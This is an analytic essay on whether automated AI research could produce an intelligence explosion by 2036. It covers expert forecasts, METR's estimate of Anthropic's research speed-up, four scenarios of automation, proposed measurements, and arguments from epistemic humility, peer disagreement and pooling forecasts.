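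Individual experts are unsure too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts comes from each panelist spreading probability over many years, and the other half comes from disagreement between panelists. The variance of a pooled forecast is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their central estimates. If these two parts are equal, agreement on a central date would halve the variance but reduce the standard deviation by only 29%, so most of the spread would remain.

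### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and the answers explain some of these differences. Twenty of the researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would amplify every other risk, or that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so the disagreement was mostly about how serious the obstacles are.

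Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that language models would produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. A professor described research as an enormous search over design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Fifteen of the 25 researchers, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

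Company researchers have seen more of the evidence. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember the objections of two and four years ago and know they turned out to be false. But participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies have to impress investors. Academics face pressures too, and one said that raising an intelligence explosion at a university risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Better information and biased selection would each produce this divide, and a single round of interviews can't separate their effects. Asking researchers for forecasts before and after they join a company would separate them better.

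The track record of recent forecasts gives some support to the company view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while superforecasters and most AI experts underestimated progress.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to AI researchers as a whole, because the ways Field and colleagues recruited participants favour people who already take the subject seriously. They found seven by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Of the 182 people they invited, 157 declined or didn't reply. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts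 into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles", and did not measure how consistently different readers would assign those categories.

Participants named observations that would change their minds, and events in 2026 have tested some of them. One said that if task horizons kept doubling, it would be possible to predict when future progress would happen, and wondered when they would reach 40 hours. Another said to watch for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff now report an even larger gain, but METR gives those reports very little weight.

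### What superforecasters would need to see

In their 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the eight experts and ten superforecasters, who disagreed so widely about extreme events, whether growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold. Effective compute combines better algorithms with more computing power. If developers would have needed 100 times as much computing power to match a new model using old algorithms, effective compute has grown 100-fold. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

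The experts' median probability of acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. A single expert who gave both of the experts' median answers would be treating success on month-long projects as almost no evidence of acceleration, which would be odd for someone who expects automated research to matter. But the medians of eight people's answers need not be consistent with each other, and with so few participants the small change may be noise. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently.

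Easier tests didn't help settle the disagreement. Both groups said they would learn little if AI scored 1.4 on RE-Bench, because many of them already expected it to do so by 2027. That score is roughly the average of the best human scores on the benchmark's day-long machine learning problems. By the end of 2025, AI had reached 1.13.

Experts and superforecasters would still disagree widely about the effects on society even if a threefold acceleration occurred. Experts generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to cause huge changes in energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such changes. Measuring research speed could therefore settle the dispute about acceleration but leave almost all of the disagreement about the world of 2036 unresolved.

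### Four pictures of automated research

Participants at the Georgetown workshop, held in July 2025, repeatedly talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research and raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Progress soon overcomes each bottleneck, and people do and understand less and less of the work.
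- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the work yields too little to drive further rounds of improvement, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- In the bottleneck picture, which follows Amdahl's law, AI speeds up coding and experiments but can't do certain other work, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres. That work limits the pace, and people remain closely involved.
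- In the expanding pie, AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, with people still central to it.

In all four pictures, AI does more research at first and progress speeds up, so evidence from that early period can't easily distinguish between them. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, because people on each side can use their assumptions to explain contrary evidence as temporary.

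In 2025, for example, AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon improve. By the end of that year, the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, had tripled, which fits the fast-progress explanation better. But people who expect slow progress can reply that developers first automate the tasks easiest to specify and check, so succeeding at those only means developers reach the tasks that resist automation sooner.

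Evidence does little to settle a disagreement when both camps thought it about equally likely. A result multiplies the odds between two views by the ratio of its probabilities under each view. Suppose one camp thought a result 80% likely and the other 70%. Seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first camp by 8/7, or about 1.14. Ten independent results of this kind, all favouring the same camp, would multiply the odds by about 3.8, which would take a neutral observer from 50% to only 79%. A single result that one camp thought 80% likely and the other 10% would multiply the odds by 8, more than those ten results combined.

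In 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups looked for a near-term prediction on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. They wrote in a joint essay in Asterisk that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world at the start of that year would look much as it did in 2025.

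The disagreement was about what would come later. *AI 2027* predicted that automated research would lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the need for real-world feedback would prevent that. They added that their whole position might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

A year later, the agreement about the near term had broken down. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of capability is close to the joint essay's strong AGI, and it would arrive at least a year before the date all five had thought too early. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds just as much, the two groups now disagree about an outcome that will be known within 14 months.

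### Testing the pictures on the evidence of 2026

Much more evidence about automated research has appeared since the workshop. Most of it comes from AI companies or from people who depend on them for access, so the source matters when weighing the evidence.

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level supervision from people, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the company's automation figures to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Someone who holds the bottleneck picture can reply that if this work had taken 26% of the working time, and AI now did it instantly, research overall would be only 1.35 times faster. In the expanding pie picture, we can infer little from a rising share unless we know whether new human tasks were added to the total.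 All three interpretations fit the same two numbers, as Toner and colleagues expected.

A better test is how fast the models themselves improve. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was worded less confidently. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

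Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Admitting that it has crossed the threshold means more expense and scrutiny, while evidence of fast progress could appeal to investors as the company prepares to go public. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusions. METR criticised the staff survey behind the report for its small sample and its framing. It also thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

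METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the most important evidence of the year, but it is hard to check. It relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

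When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR estimates, with uncertainty, that AI explains about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

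In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. Under Amdahl's law, the reported gain is compatible with a much smaller one across the company. If AI made a little under half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.7 times faster. Staff may also have overestimated how much AI helps them.

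METR's stake is less direct than Anthropic's. It took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic supplied free computing, and METR acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI provide access and computing for its work. It might be cautious about criticising them because it needs their cooperation to continue. It also exists to warn about dangerous AI, which might make it too ready to see signs of danger. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended removing most of the important evidence, saying it could show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to tell which of the four pictures the evidence supports.

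The estimate did change some minds. Before it appeared, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasters had published numbers that could be checked against the estimate, and it made them expect automated research sooner. Because they already thought it likely to be fast, their revisions moved them further from the sceptics.

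Sceptics made no comparable prediction. The joint essay in Asterisk said that partial automation would speed up research, "but not dramatically so", without specifying how large a speed-up would be dramatic. Anthropic's policy uses "dramatic acceleration" for a doubling, and the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has probably reached that level. Narayanan and Kapoor could still call a doubling ordinary, since people do much of the research and AI mainly assists them. METR reported seeing no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but according to Infobae it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

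Progress can also speed up without sustaining its own acceleration. Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July that the feedback from AI to research was still too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill also write for METR. Because the feedback has been getting stronger, their estimate fits the early part of an explosion as well as it fits a world where AI has doubled the pace of research but the new pace soon levels off. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if the trend continued in a straight line, there would be a superhuman AI researcher by July or December 2027, depending on whether they accept engineers' reports of how much AI already helped a year ago.

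Evidence from OpenAI also supports both camps. Naam, who has no access to the company's internal data, interprets its results on real research tasks as roughly flat. OpenAI's figures show that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46% between March and October. The company has a reason to want visible progress, since it aims to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. But the two claims partly concern different levels of reliability, because agents that succeed 46% of the time still fail a test that requires 80%.

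In a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had them carry out the research from beginning to end. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. The bottleneck picture predicts this if judgment is harder to automate than coding. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, although they might have been hard on work that differed from their own. Kirgis has also written with Kapoor and Narayanan about the unreliability of AI agents, so the study comes from people close to the sceptical side.

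Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. A workshop accepts less finished work than the main conference, and we can't tell from one accepted paper how many were rejected. Both studies show what AI could do on a few occasions, but not how often it produces research that other researchers would use.

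Chan and colleagues weigh much of this evidence and conclude that an explosion is possible. Four of the 22 authors list affiliations with large AI developers: Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek (Anthropic). One of the paper's main figures, that AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, comes from a company report that Clark co-wrote. Companies may benefit if people believe they are close to a breakthrough. But Chan and colleagues also ask governments to consider audits and limits that would restrict those companies, and they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. The paper's reliance on company figures is a bigger weakness than its authors' jobs, because independent researchers have few other figures to use.

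### Measurements that would separate the camps

The four pictures start out alike but imply different things about what should happen inside an AI company as automation continues.

| Measurement | Explosion | Fizzle | Bottleneck | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Settles at a higher level | Can stay high |
| Share of research done by AI | Approaches all of it | Keeps rising | Stops short of some tasks | High for old tasks, low for new ones |
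| Work left to people | Very little | Less and less | The same difficult tasks | New kinds of task |

The pace of progress can distinguish an intelligence explosion from an acceleration that fizzles out, but the share of research that AI does, which companies like to publish, can't. If METR repeated its assessment of Anthropic in late 2027 and again found models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, the bottleneck view would be more plausible. If it found them improving five times as fast, that would be hard to explain without strong feedback. The comparison would need to hold other causes constant, particularly growth in spending, and METR would have to be able to publish its evidence.

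Distinguishing the bottleneck from the expanding pie requires a record of what human researchers do. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether people keep taking on new types of work that are hard for AI, and comparing how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. If managers gave most of it to AI-designed experiments, that would show they trusted AI's judgment about what to try. Hiring is a slower signal, because AI could take over most of the work before the company changed whom it employed.

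Toner and colleagues also sort research tasks into four ascending levels: software engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. When they published in January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for the top two. METR has since asked AI to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. People who expect an explosion should expect AI to produce useful designs soon after it masters experiments, while those who expect a bottleneck should expect it to stay at the level of experiments for years. Few tests separate these views so clearly, and outsiders could run this one on publicly available models, though those are probably a few months behind the best internal ones.

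Companies have usually added staff and computing power together, so past data can't show how well researchers can do without computing power. Finding out requires a different kind of test. Suppose a company gave groups of AI agents the same research problem and varied the number of agents and the amount of computing power separately. If agents and computing power have equal weight, the usual formula for combining inputs predicts the following amounts of research effort, where σ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

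| Number of agents | Computing power for experiments | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the top and bottom rows, where both inputs grow together, the result is the same whether or not computing power is a bottleneck, so only the middle rows distinguish the two cases. There, ten times as many agents on the same chips do more than four times as much research if σ is 2, but less than twice as much if σ is 0.5. With σ at 2, an explosion remains possible if r is high enough.

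The experiment would need a second stage, because agents with little computing power might find many ideas that work in small models but fail in large ones. The company would have to try the best ideas from each group in a bigger training run and count how many still worked. It would also have to repeat the test with newer agents, which might design better small experiments. All this would take a lot of computing power that the company could otherwise use for its next model.

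Company spending data would be weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because spending responds to many other things, but it would be cheaper to collect and could still help. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. If the price of running AI researchers fell sharply, a shift in spending towards experiments would suggest that AI researchers can't easily replace experiments, while much higher spending on AI researchers would suggest that they can.

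Most of these measurements will not exist by 2027, the year for which a superhuman AI researcher is forecast. The forecast may also be hard to score, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between AI and the world's best human researchers, and no company will face that choice. The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows development. The forecasters are calling for a pause, which would leave the dispute over their forecast unresolved.

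## What epistemic humility requires of a forecast

The dispute over an intelligence explosion will probably not be settled before governments, companies and ordinary people have to form a view of 2036. A common recommendation is epistemic humility, which means holding beliefs no more confidently than the evidence, one's own reliability and informed disagreement allow. Any one of these can lower confidence. A forecaster may have good evidence but a poor record of interpreting it, or a good record but equally reliable colleagues who interpret the same evidence differently.

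### Four common confusions

A forecaster who gives an intelligence explosion before 2036 a 1% chance is 99% confident that none will happen, which is a strong claim even though the low number can look humble. An insurer can be that confident that a particular house won't burn down this year because it has records of many thousands of houses, but nobody has comparable records of automated AI research.

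Humility also does not mean deferring to the median expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. A planner who planned only for 2050 would be more certain than the experts, who are very unsure.

Refusing to forecast is another mistake. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts. That limit is reasonable, and he still made a forecast for those ten years. A finance ministry that leaves AI out of its projections for 2036 because "nobody can know" has in practice assumed that AI will have no effect.

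Humility is also different from caution, which concerns action rather than belief. Someone who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 10% may still carry an umbrella, and a surgeon who is unsure of a diagnosis may have to operate at once.

There is no neutral forecast to fall back on either. Someone who claims to know nothing about when an explosion might happen, and spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years, gives it a 1% chance in the next ten years. Spreading it evenly over fifty years gives 20%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of range, and someone who knows nothing can't justify either range.

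### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Toby Ord applies epistemic humility to timelines in the essay he wrote for Forethought in March 2026. He thinks most people should have neither short nor long timelines but broad ones. His argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. You have no strong reason to think you see the matter more clearly than they do.
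3. Many of them are very unsure themselves.
4. You should therefore spread your own probability over a wide range of dates.

A narrow forecast implies that people with other views are very unlikely to have seen something you missed. Ord points out that when equals disagree, the other person has seen something you missed half the time. He adds that the people who disagree come from different fields, and that no individual is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

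His main example of an unsure expert is Kokotajlo. The table compares Kokotajlo's distribution, as it stood when Ord wrote, with Ord's own.

| Chance that it has arrived | Kokotajlo: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ord: AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress |
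|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | about 2029 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% | after 2050 | about 2126 |

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. He imagines Kokotajlo explaining his own distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the distribution but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

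Other forecasts that Ord cites are also broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Epoch AI's co-founder Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions had the same general shape and overlapped a good deal. Each of the leading estimates Epoch AI collected that year had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

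Some informed people give narrow ranges. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also moved much of their probability into 2027 since Ord wrote. These forecasts weaken Ord's evidence that experts are unsure, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that evidence. Even if each expert were nearly certain of a different year, someone who couldn't tell which one was right would still need a broad distribution.

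The argument doesn't determine how broad the distribution should be. Someone could accept every premise and choose an upper limit of 60 years instead of 100. It also applies less directly to whether an explosion will happen by 2036, because a single probability can't be broad or narrow. For that question, humility means staying away from 0% and 100% while informed people disagree.

### Disagreement between equals

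Philosophers have studied what you should do when someone who seems as well placed as you to judge a question reaches a different conclusion. Thomas Kelly (2006) defines epistemic peers as people who are equal in intelligence, care, honesty and similar virtues, and who have considered the same evidence and arguments.

On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) explains the view's appeal with two thermometers that have been equally reliable. If yours reads 68 degrees and mine reads 72, I have no reason to trust mine more just because it is mine. The view treats people's judgments the same way, so if an agnostic gives God's existence a 50% chance and an atheist gives it 10%, both should move to 30%.

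The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen have argued for giving substantial weight to peers' opinions. In Christensen's best-known example, five people split a restaurant bill. If two of them are equally good at arithmetic and work out different shares, neither should assume that the other made the mistake. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) uses this example to motivate the view.

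Elga supports equal weight by asking what would happen without it. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results, and one of them stays 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that she was the better judge, with no evidence except her own opinions.

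Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. If one gives a hypothesis 70% and the other gives it 30%, both should move to 50% under that view, even if the evidence strongly favours one estimate. Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, they should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently.

Kelly's example is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues, one after another, mistakenly reject the proof. She should become less confident, because she knows she can make errors without noticing. But a genuine proof is extremely strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to recognise it shouldn't cancel it out. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by arguing that something close to equal weight must be right. *More hope for conciliationism* explains that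 the dispute is hard to resolve because you seem to ignore part of your evidence whether you change your view or keep it.

For most people forecasting an intelligence explosion, the two views have similar implications, because nobody has anything like a proof. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, fall on both sides of 1 and come from poor data. When the original evidence is this weak, other people's judgments are a large part of the total evidence, so even on Kelly's view forecasters should move a long way towards their peers' estimates. The two views would differ more for someone with much better evidence, such as a researcher who had read the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. But that researcher would have few peers outside the two organisations, since outsiders haven't seen the same evidence.

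Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. If he is right, two forecasters who put the probability of an intelligence explosion at 30% and 40% might both be reasonable, and neither would have to change their estimate. The same evidence is much less likely to justify both 1% and 90%.

### Who counts as a peer

Elga accepts that people often don't regard their opponents as peers on complicated questions. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of the dying, so each already thinks the other has poor judgment on such matters. The same can happen with AI. A sceptic may think that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do and that research depends on rare insights. The sceptic then thinks that someone who expects an explosion is wrong on both points and will probably be wrong on the next question too,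 and the other person thinks the same about the sceptic.

If this were a good enough reason to dismiss opponents, hardly anyone with settled views on AI would need to accept Ord's argument. A track record is a fairer test of reliability because it doesn't depend on the disputed questions. Recent AI progress has somewhat favoured people who expected it to be fast, but short-term accuracy has so far been almost no guide to whose long-term views to trust. Neither camp therefore has a record good enough to justify ignoring the other.

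Counting heads is unreliable too, because views cluster by employer and colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two independent ones. If ten employees of an AI company and ten academics each have that correlation within their group, and the groups are independent of each other, all twenty are worth fewer than four. Asking another ten people at the same company would add very little.

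### Why the pooling rule matters

Someone who has chosen their peers still has to combine those peers' forecasts. Suppose three people give an intelligence explosion before 2036 chances of 90%, 20% and 1%. The plain average is 37%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 9, 0.25 and about 0.01. The cube root of their product is 0.28, which is a probability of 22%.

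| Rule | Forecasts of 90%, 20% and 1% | Forecasts of 90%, 20% and 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 37% | 37% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 22% | 6% |

Lowering the third person's forecast from 1% to 0.01% hardly changes the average but greatly reduces the geometric mean. That is appropriate if they have excellent evidence for such an extreme figure, and harmful if they chose it carelessly. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

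The rules also differ in whether it matters if forecasts are combined before or after they are revised for new evidence. Suppose the forecasters learn of evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is going to happen as if it isn't. Averaging their forecasts first gives 37%, which rises to 70% after revision. If each forecaster revises first, the forecasts become 97%, 50% and 4%, which average only 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives 53% in either order. Averaging after revision can also give 70%, but only if forecasters who had considered the evidence more likely get more weight.

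In *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, Wilson (2010) finds this kind of problem in Elga's version of equal weight, where the result can depend on whether you take account of a peer's opinion before or after other evidence. Jehle and Fitelson reject several obvious ways to define equal weight precisely as untenable, and they call the versions they end up with tenable but not necessarily desirable.

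Ord's conclusion also depends on the rule for combining forecasts. Suppose one expert's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030 and another's is centred on 2045, both with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging the two probabilities for each year gives a forecast with two peaks and an 80% interval of about 20 years, from 2027 to 2047. Taking the geometric mean of the two curves instead gives a single peak between 2037 and 2038, which both experts considered very unlikely, and an 80% interval of less than eight years.

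Averaging makes more sense when experts disagree about which model is right, because it keeps open the possibility that one of them is right and the other wrong. Much of the dispute over an explosion is of this kind, and Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the three distributions from 2023. The geometric mean is more suitable when people share a model but have different evidence. In the example with three forecasts, choosing between the two methods matters less than combining the forecasts at all, since both results, 22% and 37%, are far from 1% and 90%.

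### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Pooling treats an explosion as an open question on which every informed view deserves weight. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict one bear a high burden of proof. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, through a sustained period of accelerating growth. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he thinks the hypothesis relies on assumptions about growth that are too strong.

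Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability (how likely it is before considering the specific evidence for it). Extraordinary claims need strong evidence. Raising a prior of 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while raising a prior of 20% to 50% takes evidence that is only four times as likely.

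Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt, including bottlenecks, physical limits and the fact that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He attributes this decline mainly to the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty.

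His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

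Thorstad then argues that the leading philosophical defences don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that such gains would continue.

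In his 2014 model, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier. Intelligence in the model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justifies the assumption by supposing that computing improved at its historical pace with roughly constant effort, but keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

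These are strong objections to Chalmers and Bostrom but weaker ones to the later models, which already include diminishing returns. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% increase in cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, raises the growth rate by (r − 1)%, where r is the lower of his two rates of return. If r is 1.07, the growth rate rises by 0.07%, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad knows that some models include diminishing returns, and he can reply that someone still has to show that returns would stay above 1 as AI improved by many orders of magnitude, which nobody has done.

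Ideas also become harder to find more quickly when research speeds up. *Making AI Inevitable* cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. If AI fitted a century of discoveries into a decade, and research productivity fell as much as it normally would in a century, productivity would end the decade at about 1/200 of its starting level. Growth in the number of automated researchers would have to offset that decline.

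Thorstad's argument from linear improvement depends heavily on the unit of measurement. On the usual chess rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to suggest measures of performance that consistently grow exponentially, and a year later METR published one, the task horizon. But the choice of scale can make the same progress look linear or exponential, so neither description is strong evidence about whether an explosion is likely.

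An explosion could also be much smaller than the one Thorstad rejects. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophical criticism and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly lead quickly to changes that matter for safety. On Chan and colleagues' definition, an explosion only has to compress years of progress into months. Someone could accept Thorstad's whole argument about machines vastly more intelligent than people and still give this smaller event a substantial probability.

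### Which past to extrapolate

Whether an intelligence explosion is extraordinary depends on what you compare it with. Forecasters often get a starting probability from how frequently something happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. For accelerating growth, two natural reference classes lead to opposite conclusions.

In 2020 the researcher David Roodman fitted a curve of accelerating growth to estimates of the world economy over thousands of years. Early farming societies took many centuries to double their total output, while the twentieth-century world economy took only decades. On this type of curve, called hyperbolic, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and extending the curve far enough gives infinite output at a finite date. Further acceleration would continue a very long pattern, even if output never becomes infinite.

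The last century in rich countries suggests the opposite. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a hundred years. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without producing a lasting acceleration. An explosion would have no precedent in this record.

One explanation for the difference is that population growth and economic growth used to reinforce each other. More people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. That feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If companies could turn profits directly into more AI workers, the feedback might return, and the older record would then be more relevant than the recent one. But this assumes that AI workers can replace people in most jobs, including research, which is part of what the experts dispute.

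Past population forecasts also give reason for caution. Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. That year is nearly over, and the population is a little above 8 billion. The curve fit the past well but failed because people changed their behaviour. The long record of economic growth can also be read as a few jumps, each from one fairly steady growth rate to a faster one. On that reading, AI might cause another jump without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

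The choice of reference class can matter more than any evidence that is likely to appear soon. If one forecaster starts from the long record with a prior of 30%, and another starts from the last century with 1%, both might then see evidence that is five times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming than if one isn't. The first would move to 68% and the second to 5%, even though they agree about the new evidence. Epistemic humility requires each of them to give some weight to the other's starting point unless they have a strong reason to reject it, though it doesn't settle which starting point is right.

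### What humility allows

A high probability of an explosion by 2036 is hard to justify because several conditions must all hold. The software route works only if AI takes over nearly all AI research in time, r is high enough, no other input blocks progress, and nobody deliberately stops it. To reach 90% overall, a forecaster has to give each condition about 97%, assuming the earlier ones are met. Giving each one 32% brings the overall forecast down to about 1%.

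This gives sceptics an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. The steps are also related, since bottlenecks would probably be easier to overcome if AI had already automated research and r was high. Someone who gave every step 32% should ask whether they would still give the later steps 32% after seeing the earlier ones happen. An explosion could also come through better or more plentiful chips, which raises the total probability.

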